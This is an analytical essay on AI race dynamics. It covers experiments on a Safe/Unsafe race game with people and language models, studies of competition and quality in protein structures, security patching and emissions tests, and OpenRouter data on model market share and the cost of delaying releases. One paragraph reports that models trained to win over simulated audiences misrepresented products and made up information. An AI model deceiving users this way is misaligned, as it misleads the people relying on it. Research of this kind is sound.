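A wins with 107.4 units, or about £2.15. A chose Unsafe in two of the five rounds, so if the limit is 60%, A has a 24% chance of losing the whole amount. B keeps 5.6 units, about 11p, for certain.

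If B had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie, with 57 units for each player before any setback. After allowing for B's own 24% risk, the tie would have been worth 43 units to B on average, and at a limit of 90% it would still have been worth 36. A player who is behind has almost nothing to lose, so the rules alone give that player a strong reason to take risks.

Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61.2 units each at the 10% limit, 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%. Unsafe is therefore the better choice for both players at the 10% limit, so it would be odd to call it reckless there. At the higher limits, both would do better to stay Safe, but either can gain by choosing Unsafe against a rival who stays Safe. One Unsafe move is enough to beat a player who always chooses Safe. In a nine-round race at the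 90% limit, that move carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 units to 99.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. To measure appetite for risk, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before racing. The options ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

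The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often at the 90% limit than at the 60% limit, but people chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's choice of gamble to predict their behaviour in the race, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. (A figure caption in the paper states the difference the wrong way round.) The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the regressions, which adjust for nationality among other things. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. So it is unclear whether people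 responded to the risk limit.

The remaining results are exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed. In the strongest result, among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing Safe) were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe (regression coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then do so about 65% of the time. A simpler regression gives a single ratio of 2.3 for all players.

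But the effect shrinks in the preregistered test of risk appetite, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient on the rival's last move falls to 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.3, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). If both players in a pair play Unsafe a lot, one's Unsafe move will often follow the other's even when neither is reacting. Such pairs may account for some of the larger estimate.

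Players who opened with Unsafe had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later compared with other players, although this difference is also not statistically significant in the fullest regression. That regression leaves most of the variation between decisions unexplained, scoring 0.04 on a measure of fit for which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

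The paper's title rests on one of its weaker results. In the fullest regression, being a step behind multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out the first-round choice. It also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives a different figure for each combination of last moves:

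| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

If falling behind drove people to take risks, every figure should be negative. In the second row, which covers players who have just lost half a step to a rival, the size of the gap hardly matters, though the estimate is imprecise. These players choose Unsafe more often than players whose rival chose Safe. But a player loses ground only when the rival alone chooses Unsafe, so it is hard to tell whether these players are trying to catch up or just copying their rival.

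The title could still be true. People who like playing Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look less careful than they would if the researchers had assigned positions at random. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. In the simpler regression, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play, and the association weakens once the regression accounts for the first-round choice, a rough sign of a player's inclination. That fits this explanation but doesn't show that the title is true. There is better evidence that players react to a rival's last move, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading any of these coefficients as causal.

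An experiment can avoid the problem by giving some players a head start. Kassab and Xie did this in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), where players racing for a patent chose how much to invest in research each round. Tied players invested most and followers least, with leaders in between. In the patent race in Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind. Neither result suggests that laggards try hardest. However, players in Kassab and Xie's race pay for their investment even if they lose, while a laggard in the AI race can take risks for free. This could explain the difference in behaviour.

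The best supporting evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied professionals competing for large rewards. Those just behind the leaders took greater risks when they learned their rank, and risk-taking was lower towards both ends of the ranking. If labs behave similarly, a close second would be more likely to take risks than a lab far behind.

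A bigger gap in the evidence on competitive pressure is that every participant in the AI race had a rival, and the prize never changed. Without a group playing alone, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe also paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it even without a rival. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) did vary competition, by changing how much firms earn when they are technologically level. Stronger competition increased research spending by level firms and reduced it among laggards, especially over short horizons. The game didn't involve safety, but the same method would work in one that did.

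### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the human experiment, tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the two-player game. Most were small, cheap models, despite the words "Frontier LLMs" in the paper's subtitle. Each played against a copy of itself, producing 60 records of play per model. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, closest to GPT-5.4-nano.

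The models also differed in how they responded to the risk limit. These are the shares of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with a full breakdown (the figures for people leave out the first round):

| Player | 10% limit | 60% limit | 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
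| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the limit, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its overall rate of 33% implies that it almost never chose Unsafe at 60% either. When both players make the same choice, Unsafe pays more at 10% and Safe pays more at 60% and 90%, so Opus 5 was making the choice that pays more against a copy of itself. It might play quite differently against another model or a person.

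The paper's title refers to the variety of sequences that people produced. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group similar records of the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every Opus 5 record that the program could classify fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and over half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because it sets 340 people against 60 runs of a single model. One person playing 60 times might look repetitive too. As a group, the seven models varied a great deal.

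The AI models also differed in what best predicted their next move. For people, the rival's last move was the best predictor, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model of their choices. The figure was 51% for Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players. Opus 5 probably wasn't reacting to its rival, despite a figure of 43%. Both copies of it nearly always made the same choice at a given risk limit, so the rival's last move mostly reflected which limit applied.

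Instructions had a much larger effect than anything that happened in the race. Models chose Unsafe 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points more often when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks than when it described a very cautious one. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. These results are hard to compare, because the experimenters assigned the models an attitude to risk but only measured the people's.

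Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model shows the steady increase one might expect from theories in which more rivals make a race more dangerous. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race and loses 0.2 in a five-player race. The results therefore don't separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of a worse reward for safety.

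In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did seem to take more risks when it fell behind. It chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time in last place and 19.7% in the lead. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it instead chose Unsafe less often in last place (50.2%) than in the lead (63.2%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the leading copies were ahead because they had already chosen Unsafe more often, a problem that also affects the human data.

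It is also uncertain how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that wasn't among them. It was correct 97.4% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22.2% of the time when updating the state of the race and 16.7% when calculating expected payoffs. Much stronger models may not have this difficulty, but without testing them, it's hard to know whether a model that played cautiously was following a strategy or reacting to the word "unsafe" in the prompt.

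### From players to firms

The best-supported result for human players is that they react to a rival's last move, but this depends on information that labs often lack. After each round, the players could see whether their rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe. A lab sees a competitor's release date and perhaps its system card, but it can't easily tell how much testing the competitor skipped. It might wrongly assume that a fast rival skipped testing, and then skip its own. Players couldn't make that mistake because the only way to move faster in the game was to choose Unsafe.

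The risk is also unusual because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties. In reality, a lab in second place can still release a model that helps criminals. Real firms could be less careful than the players, since others bear most of the harm, or more careful, since they can still be blamed if they lose the race.

The small stakes make the comparison just as uncertain. The prize was £2, and the total bonus could not exceed £5. People may gamble more freely with £2 than an executive would with a company, but an executive also has far more to gain by winning. The race took a few minutes, and the players had no regulators to satisfy or reputation to protect afterwards. They also had no customers who could reward them for being careful or leave them for being slow.

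Some studies have used richer settings, with less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and technology firms. According to its facilitators, the firms usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players can't say one thing and do another in a game with two buttons. However, the evidence comes from three facilitators' recollections. The game is also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and players who expect a dangerous race may act one out.

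*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. The trained models sold more but also misrepresented products more. Models trained for social media gained engagement and made up more information. This differs from a race to release, because the training changed how the models behaved and no lab had to decide whether to wait. It does suggest that a lab could make a model less honest by optimising it for popularity, even with no deadline. However, the audiences were simulated, and a developer whose code fails to run is more likely to notice a false claim than a simulated shopper reading a sales pitch.

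## What races do to quality in science, software and vehicle testing

In the race games, the experimenters' rules made going faster less safe. In real work, hurrying might do little harm, and rivalry might even make people more careful. Few studies measure these effects inside AI labs, but economists have measured them among scientists racing to publish, software companies fixing security flaws and garages testing car emissions, and found that they differ by field.

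### Rushed protein structures

In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's quality scores into one index: the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the proposed structure and data held back for checking, and the share of the protein's building blocks at implausible angles. The archive calculates or verifies the scores itself, so the scientists can't inflate them.

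In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who works on a project for time m expects a reward of

P · Q(m) · e^(−rm) · [πc₁ + (1 − π)c₂].

P is the project's potential, Q its quality, r the discount rate and π the chance of finishing first. The shares of credit for finishing first and second are c₁ and c₂. Spending more time on the project raises Q but lowers π. Because P multiplies everything, higher potential gives a lone scientist no extra reason to hurry, and it leads to rushing only by attracting rivals.

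To measure potential, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's citations from facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company labs, about 10% of the high-potential ones were in a detectable race, compared with 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures two and a half months sooner, when a typical structure took 1.8 years, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

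Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the protein shrank the quality gap by only a tenth, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for ordinary labs, and have much less at stake in being first. If difficulty caused the whole gap, their work should deteriorate just as much on high-potential proteins. It deteriorated less, as the regression coefficients show:

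| High-potential structures compared with low-potential ones | Ordinary labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

Hill and Stein prefer 0.39 as their estimate of the effect of competition, and consider it conservative. To get it, they subtract the genomics groups' own decline in quality, which could come from hidden difficulty or from some remaining desire to be first. Only the part due to hidden difficulty should be subtracted, so the estimate may be too low. On low-potential proteins, the two kinds of team did equally good work.

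The groups also chose smaller and less studied proteins, so the comparison isn't an experiment. They deposited their structures over a year sooner on average, probably in part because they seldom stopped to write a paper, and still did better work on the important ones. Elapsed time is a poor measure of care when organisations work differently, and that applies to AI labs' release schedules.

A more direct test gave a weaker result. Structures that were actually in a race were barely worse than others (0.018 standard deviations, not statistically significant). Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, because scientists respond to the races they fear, and most of those never appear in the data. To get around this, they compared human proteins with other proteins. Human proteins have more medical uses and are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Work on them also took about two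 months less, and their structures scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. That supports the theory if competition is the only reason for the difference in quality, which is hard to prove.

The only randomised evidence is a survey in which Hill and Stein described an imaginary project to researchers in several fields and varied how much competition it faced. Researchers who thought the project was very competitive chose to work faster and run fewer quality checks. Their answers may not match what they would do on a real project, but because the level of competition was assigned at random, differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

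Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Hurried work can therefore accompany even a fairly modest prize for finishing first. Later teams redid the poor structures and recovered most of the quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure.

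### Faster security patches

Software offers evidence against a simple race to the bottom. The same security flaw often affects several companies' products, and the number of companies varies by flaw. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used that variation to study how competition affects the time a vendor takes to issue a patch, which is code that repairs the flaw. Vendors patched sooner when direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when the other affected companies sold different kinds of product.

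The published abstract gives no sizes for these effects, but an earlier version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because customers could compare vendors and punish the slow ones. The threat of disclosure accounted for a further 24 days, because a company that patches a shared flaw effectively shows attackers where to look in other companies' products. The final estimates may differ, and the data cover 2000 to 2003, when the software business was very different.

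Patching speed measures how well a vendor maintains a released product. It is a poor guide to how carefully the vendor checked the product beforehand, and a vendor that does better at one can do worse at the other. *Sell First Fix Later*, a theoretical paper, shows that a vendor who invests more in patching can enter the market earlier, with more bugs, because one patch repairs every copy at almost no extra cost. In the same model, a monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. An AI lab that runs its model on its own computers can also change the filters around it for every customer at once, which makes an early launch less costly to the lab, but the lab can't undo harm that someone has already done with the model.

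Competition doesn't always speed up patching either. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, examined 586 flaws in web browsers, which are free and therefore compete mainly on quality. Browser makers patched faster when the market was more concentrated, though less so when the maker itself dominated the market. Jo's model gives a possible reason. In it, each of n competing firms invests in security in proportion to the square root of (n − 1)/n². A monopolist invests nothing, because its users have no alternative. Investment per firm is highest with two firms and 20% lower with five, because there is less for each to win. Loyal users, who stay whatever happens, reduce investment further.

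Arora and colleagues compared flaws across many products, while Jo followed a single market over ten years in which much besides concentration changed. Their results disagree, so it is unclear whether a fifth or sixth competitor makes vendors more responsive. Both results fit the view that some rivalry is better than none once customers have the product.

### Lenient emissions tests

New York State requires regular emissions tests on cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price of a test, but garages can still compete for customers by passing cars that ought to fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, it found that one more station within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate 0.089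 percentage points higher.

Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that amounts to about one in eighty of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had the largest effect, about three times the average. Bennett and colleagues estimated that if every station had been a local monopoly, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure, in addition to the roughly two million that did. The worst cars produce a very large share of all pollution, so the harm was probably greater than one would expect from the count.

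Cheating is only an inference here, because the data contain test results and no record of what the mechanic did. Several comparisons make it a good one:

- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks. The rules allow two incomplete self-checks on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and not at all for the newer ones.
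- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to change garages, and competition made no significant difference to their results.
- New stations, which have few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to an extra rival as established ones did.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found another sign of manipulation. When a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

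Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These stations were not more lenient when they had neighbours, and the coefficients imply that their pass rate fell by about 0.8 points for each one. Competition for customers can't explain that fall, so crowded areas may differ in ways the regression misses. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results aren't definitively causal, since garages choose where to open.

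### Why competition helped in one case and hurt in another

Buyers can reward quality only if they can see it, and even then they may not. A customer with a vulnerable program could see which vendors had issued a patch. A driver can see the result of an emissions test, but would rather get a false pass than a fail. The quality scores of protein structures are public, but a scientist's career depends more on publishing an important structure first.

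How much buyers care about quality depends largely on who is harmed when it is poor. An unpatched software flaw exposes the vendor's customers to attack, so they have good reason to punish slow patching. The driver of a polluting car breathes little of its exhaust, but a failed emissions test can mean an expensive repair, so drivers have reason to prefer a lenient test. Poor protein structures are an intermediate case, since much of the harm falls on whoever later needs a better one.

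Testers also have a financial reason to pass cars. A test in New York cost $11 or $27, while servicing and repairs on a single car could bring in over $2,000 a year, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Self-testing doesn't always lead to leniency. Organisations that tested their own vehicles had a pass rate about four percentage points lower than comparable public garages when neither had a neighbour, but these organisations had no sales that depended on the results. Manufacturers do, and Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that researchers found more emissions cheating among carmakers that faced fiercer competition.

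### Where frontier labs fit

Developers can tell within an afternoon whether an AI model's code runs, and they can compare its price and speed with a rival's. Competition should improve those qualities, and it may also speed up repairs to security flaws in coding tools once outsiders publish them. But developers have no practical way to check whether a lab searched hard enough for dangerous capabilities. The lab writes the system card itself, and using the model in an editor doesn't show which tests were never run.

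The harms from AI also fall partly on customers and partly on other people. Prompt injection hurts the paying customer, as an unpatched software flaw does, so competition should favour protection against it. A filter against biological weapons, like an emissions test, mostly protects other people, and customers will dislike it when it blocks their innocent requests.

In testing, AI labs resemble carmakers more than emissions-inspection garages, because they run most of the tests on products they are about to sell. The outside evaluators who might correct them depend on the labs for access. But a lab has more reason to be strict than a garage does, because a disaster traced to its model could ruin it, whereas nobody traces a child's asthma to one inspection. That risk restrains a lab only to the extent that people can trace the harm and the lab believes the harm is likely.

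The comparison with garages may also overstate the pressure on labs, because labs are free to set their prices. A lab that is losing customers can charge less or build a better model without weakening its safeguards. But New York's garages cheated even though a regulator audited every station at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences, and few AI safety tests have comparable oversight.

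If labs respond to competition as garages do, the pressure should be strongest on labs with few loyal customers and in products where switching is easiest. A code editor with a model picker makes switching very easy in principle, but some customers are less likely to switch than others. Among car owners with rival garages nearby, those with luxury cars were less likely to switch than other drivers. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how many developers actually change models.

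## How fast a released model loses customers to rivals

On the marketplace OpenRouter, where changing models takes almost no effort, a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about three months. This gives labs a strong reason to keep releasing new models. It could also give them a reason to shorten testing, although the sales data don't cover testing.

### What OpenRouter records

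OpenRouter's customers can switch from one lab's model to another's by changing only the model's name in their code. They pay the lab's list price per token plus a fee, which is 5.5% for those who buy credits, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Labs also preview models on the site. OpenAI, for example, offered GPT-4.1 there as "Optimus Alpha" before its official release.

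OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, months after investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion. The price was over $7 billion according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), and $8 billion according to Albergotti's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026).

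OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model handles. Zhang, Zhang and Xu, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed the weekly figures from 437 Internet Archive copies of OpenRouter's rankings and took the last 22 weeks from its data service. Their panel covers 358 model versions from 41 companies between February 2024 and October 2026.

A version's weekly revenue is calculated by multiplying its input and output tokens by their respective list prices. Its revenue share is that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions. For example, suppose a model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If it processes 100 billion input tokens and generates 10 billion output tokens in a week, it earns $300,000 + $150,000 = $450,000. If all paid versions together earn $9 million that week, its revenue share is 5%.

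OpenRouter's customers are mostly people and companies that build applications and want to be able to switch models. Its data doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or the labs' own consumer products. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, and consumer products to change at least as fast, because labs usually make a new model the default in those products on the day of release. GitHub Copilot's business customers probably also switch more slowly than OpenRouter's, because their administrators may have to enable a new model first.

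### The speed of the decline

A new version's revenue share usually rises for a few weeks while customers adopt it, so Zhang and colleagues measured the decline from the fourth week after launch. They counted a version as "frontier" if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of all versions on sale. Among 62 such versions, the median version had lost half of its share twelve weeks later, three-quarters after twenty weeks and about 96% after a year.

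The rate of decline depends on what customers use the model for:

| Use | Decline per week, in log points | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.081 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 0.049 | 14 weeks |
| Science | 0.047 | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 0.037 | 19 weeks |
| Role-play | 0.024 | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 0.000 | No decline |

A weekly decline of 0.081 log points multiplies the share by e^(−0.081), a loss of about 7.8%. The table gives shares of tokens because OpenRouter breaks down usage by purpose in tokens. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies.

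Zhang and colleagues explain the differences with a simple formula. If rivals keep improving at the same pace as the frontier, a version's share should decline at the rate

θ(1 − s)g,

where θ is customers' sensitivity to capability, s is the version's own share and g is the yearly growth in capability. Across all uses, θ is about 2.7 per standard deviation of capability, so a model one standard deviation better than another gets about 15 times its share at the same price. Programmers are more sensitive than other customers, probably because a coding agent often fails when its model does.

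The formula fits well on average but less well for particular uses. It predicts a decline of 0.059 log points a week in programming, where the measured decline was 0.081. It predicts a decline of 0.032 in translation, where there was none.

Labs rarely respond to this decline by cutting prices. The list price of a closed model, one whose weights the lab does not release, changed in fewer than 5% of the months it was on sale. Labs compete mainly by releasing new models, so release dates matter more than they would if old models got cheaper.

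A model version earns most of its money early. Labs announce a version's retirement a median of 11 months after release, by which time it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, at a gross margin of 60%, a version must have annualised revenue of around three times its development cost within a month of launch to pay for itself. A model that cost $100 million to develop would need to earn at a rate of about $300 million a year by then. The requirement is less severe in practice because a lab can build several versions from one large training run.

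### Who takes the lost share

A model can lose share to its own developer's next release, so a falling share doesn't by itself show that customers left for rivals. Early in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic launching its replacement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Leading models faced a new rival of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks, so there are hardly any periods without a rival's release to use for comparison. A version's share fell by 0.26 log points on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the few four-week periods without one, although these mostly involved models far from the frontier. The size of the loss also had no relation to how capable the new rival was.

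Zhang and colleagues therefore used a model of demand. Each version has some appeal to customers, and its market share is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all versions on sale. Suppose two versions have appeals of 30 and 20, and so hold 60% and 40% of the market. If a third arrives with an appeal of 50, their shares fall to 30% and 20%, even though neither has become worse. To measure how fast the total was growing, the researchers used versions that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices hadn't changed, and assumed their appeal was constant. They then attributed the growth to the versions that gained share.

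By this method, newer versions from rivals took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in a year. The estimate is lower under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Taken by rivals' newer versions | Taken by the lab's own newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand model | 84% | 14% |
| A lab's versions compete more closely with each other | 79% | 36% |
| "Frontier" means the top tenth of the versions launched that week | 68% | 9% |
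| Only versions at least a year old have constant appeal | 56% | 11% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because free and minor models also take some of the share, and because a version's own appeal can change. Rivals probably account for most of the decline, but the exact fraction is uncertain. The main estimate comes from 28 versions that were still on sale a year after launch, and sampling error alone gives it a range of 63% to 112%. It can exceed 100% if a version's own appeal rises and offsets some of the loss.

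Demirer and colleagues plotted daily usage for about 20 days before and after individual launches and saw much less movement between labs. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet arrived, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced its predecessor in much the same way, although many customers kept using the older model.

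Other launches seemed to add usage without reducing anyone else's. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share of tokens within a week in August 2025, helped by partnerships with coding apps and a free offer in one of them, Roo Code. Usage of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept to its previous trend.

These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they first seem to, because customers take time to switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the response to a change in the available models happens within three weeks, so most of it falls outside a 20-day window.

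A version can also lose share without losing customers. If a version handles 20 of the market's 100 tokens and a new rival attracts 100 tokens of new work, the older version's share falls from 20% to 10%, but its usage stays the same. The demand model still counts that fall as share lost to the rival. Some of the share "lost to rivals" is therefore new work that rivals attracted, which may worry a lab less than losing existing customers.

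### Falling share, steady revenue

The market for AI models is growing so fast that a version's revenue can hold steady while its market share falls sharply. Between a typical frontier version's fourth and fifty-second weeks, total paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold. The median version still on sale after a year earned 8% less than in its fourth week, or 39% less if "frontier" is limited to the best versions launched in a given week.

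OpenRouter's paid revenue has also grown faster than the largest labs' revenue. If its market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version would have lost between 67% and 78% of its revenue. For most labs, the true fall in a version's sales is probably closer to that range than to 8%.

A lab keeps its market position much longer than any one of its models does. After a release puts a lab ahead of its main competitors, its lead in capability shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or roughly 40% to 50%. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026. Demirer and colleagues counted tokens instead of revenue and found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. The two measures can produce different leaders because a cheap model can handle more tokens than an expensive one and still earn less.

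A lab that launches late therefore keeps much of what it needs to win customers back with its next model, so any single release date matters less than the twelve-week figure suggests. But Anthropic stayed ahead by releasing often, so a lab that was late every time might lose its position.

### How many models customers use

Multihoming, the use of several labs' models side by side, should make switching easier because the customer already has the alternatives set up. Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that multihoming was common among apps on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues built on that study with data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, where it was less common. Slightly more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. Most of the firms that used several gave one model over 90% of their work, which suggests that they were mainly trying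 out the others.

The two findings describe different kinds of customer. A coding app on OpenRouter may serve thousands of people who each choose a model, so the app can use many models even if each person sticks to one. The Azure data also counted models rather than labs, and nearly all the widely used models on Azure then came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models was often buying from one lab. The data therefore shows that many firms concentrate their use on one model, but not how readily they would switch labs.

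Zhang and colleagues studied 277 apps on OpenRouter to see whether older models were losing share within apps or because the apps that relied on them were losing business. Essentially all of the decline happened within apps. In coding apps, a frontier version's share fell by 0.098 log points a week while it was among the app's ten most used models. The rate is 0.049 when the calculation includes estimated shares for some of the weeks when the version was outside the top ten.

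A new frontier version typically reached a coding app's top ten models in the same week it arrived on OpenRouter, and its share of the app's usage peaked about three weeks later. The data don't show whether users picked the new model themselves or the app made it the default.

### What a four-week delay might cost

Suppose a lab has finished a frontier programming model and holds it back for four weeks of extra safety testing. If a model waiting for release loses ground as fast as one already on sale, it will enter the market with

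e^(−0.081 × 4) ≈ 0.72

of the share it would have had, or about 28% less. A model that would have started with 10% of programming tokens would start with 7.2%. A one-week delay would cost about 8% of the starting share, and an eight-week delay about 48%.

This estimate is rough because the researchers measured how released models age, not what happens to delayed ones. Part of the decline after release comes from the lab's own newer versions, which can't take share from a model before it launches. If rivals' newer versions account for between 68% and 84% of the decline in programming, as they do across OpenRouter as a whole, the estimated loss from a four-week delay falls to between 20% and 24%. The formula's predicted decline of 0.059 gives 21%. That figure may be the better guide, because the formula isolates how far competing models improve while the lab waits, which is what a delay changes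 most directly.

These figures all assume that the model is finished, that the lab doesn't improve it during the delay, that prices stay the same, and that rivals don't change their release dates. If the lab used the four weeks to improve the model as fast as its rivals improved theirs, it would lose little or none of its starting share. Testing that finishes before the model is otherwise ready causes no delay, so the loss depends on how long testing continues past that point.

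The loss in revenue is smaller than the loss in market share because the market grows during the delay. If programming revenue grew as fast as OpenRouter's total revenue, the market would be about 23% larger after four weeks. A model with 28% less share would then start with 11% less revenue than if it had launched on time. If the market grew as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, the model would start with about 20% less. The lab would also miss four weeks of the new model's sales, though its previous model would still bring in some money.

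Even so, losing around a fifth of a new model's starting share is large enough for executives to notice. The part of that loss caused by rivals puts pressure on labs to cut safety work, whether or not they give in to it. OpenRouter doesn't record safety work, so its data can't show whether labs did less testing on models they launched soon after a rival's.

### How often labs should release

The cost of a delay also depends on how a lab plans its releases. In a second model by Zhang and colleagues, a lab's internal capability grows steadily at rate g, but customers benefit only when it releases a new version. Each release has a fixed cost, F, which covers evaluation, safety work and preparing the servers. G(Δ) is the extra yearly profit from a version that is better than the current one by an amount Δ. With a discount rate of r, the lab should release when

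gG′(Δ) = r[G(Δ) − rF].

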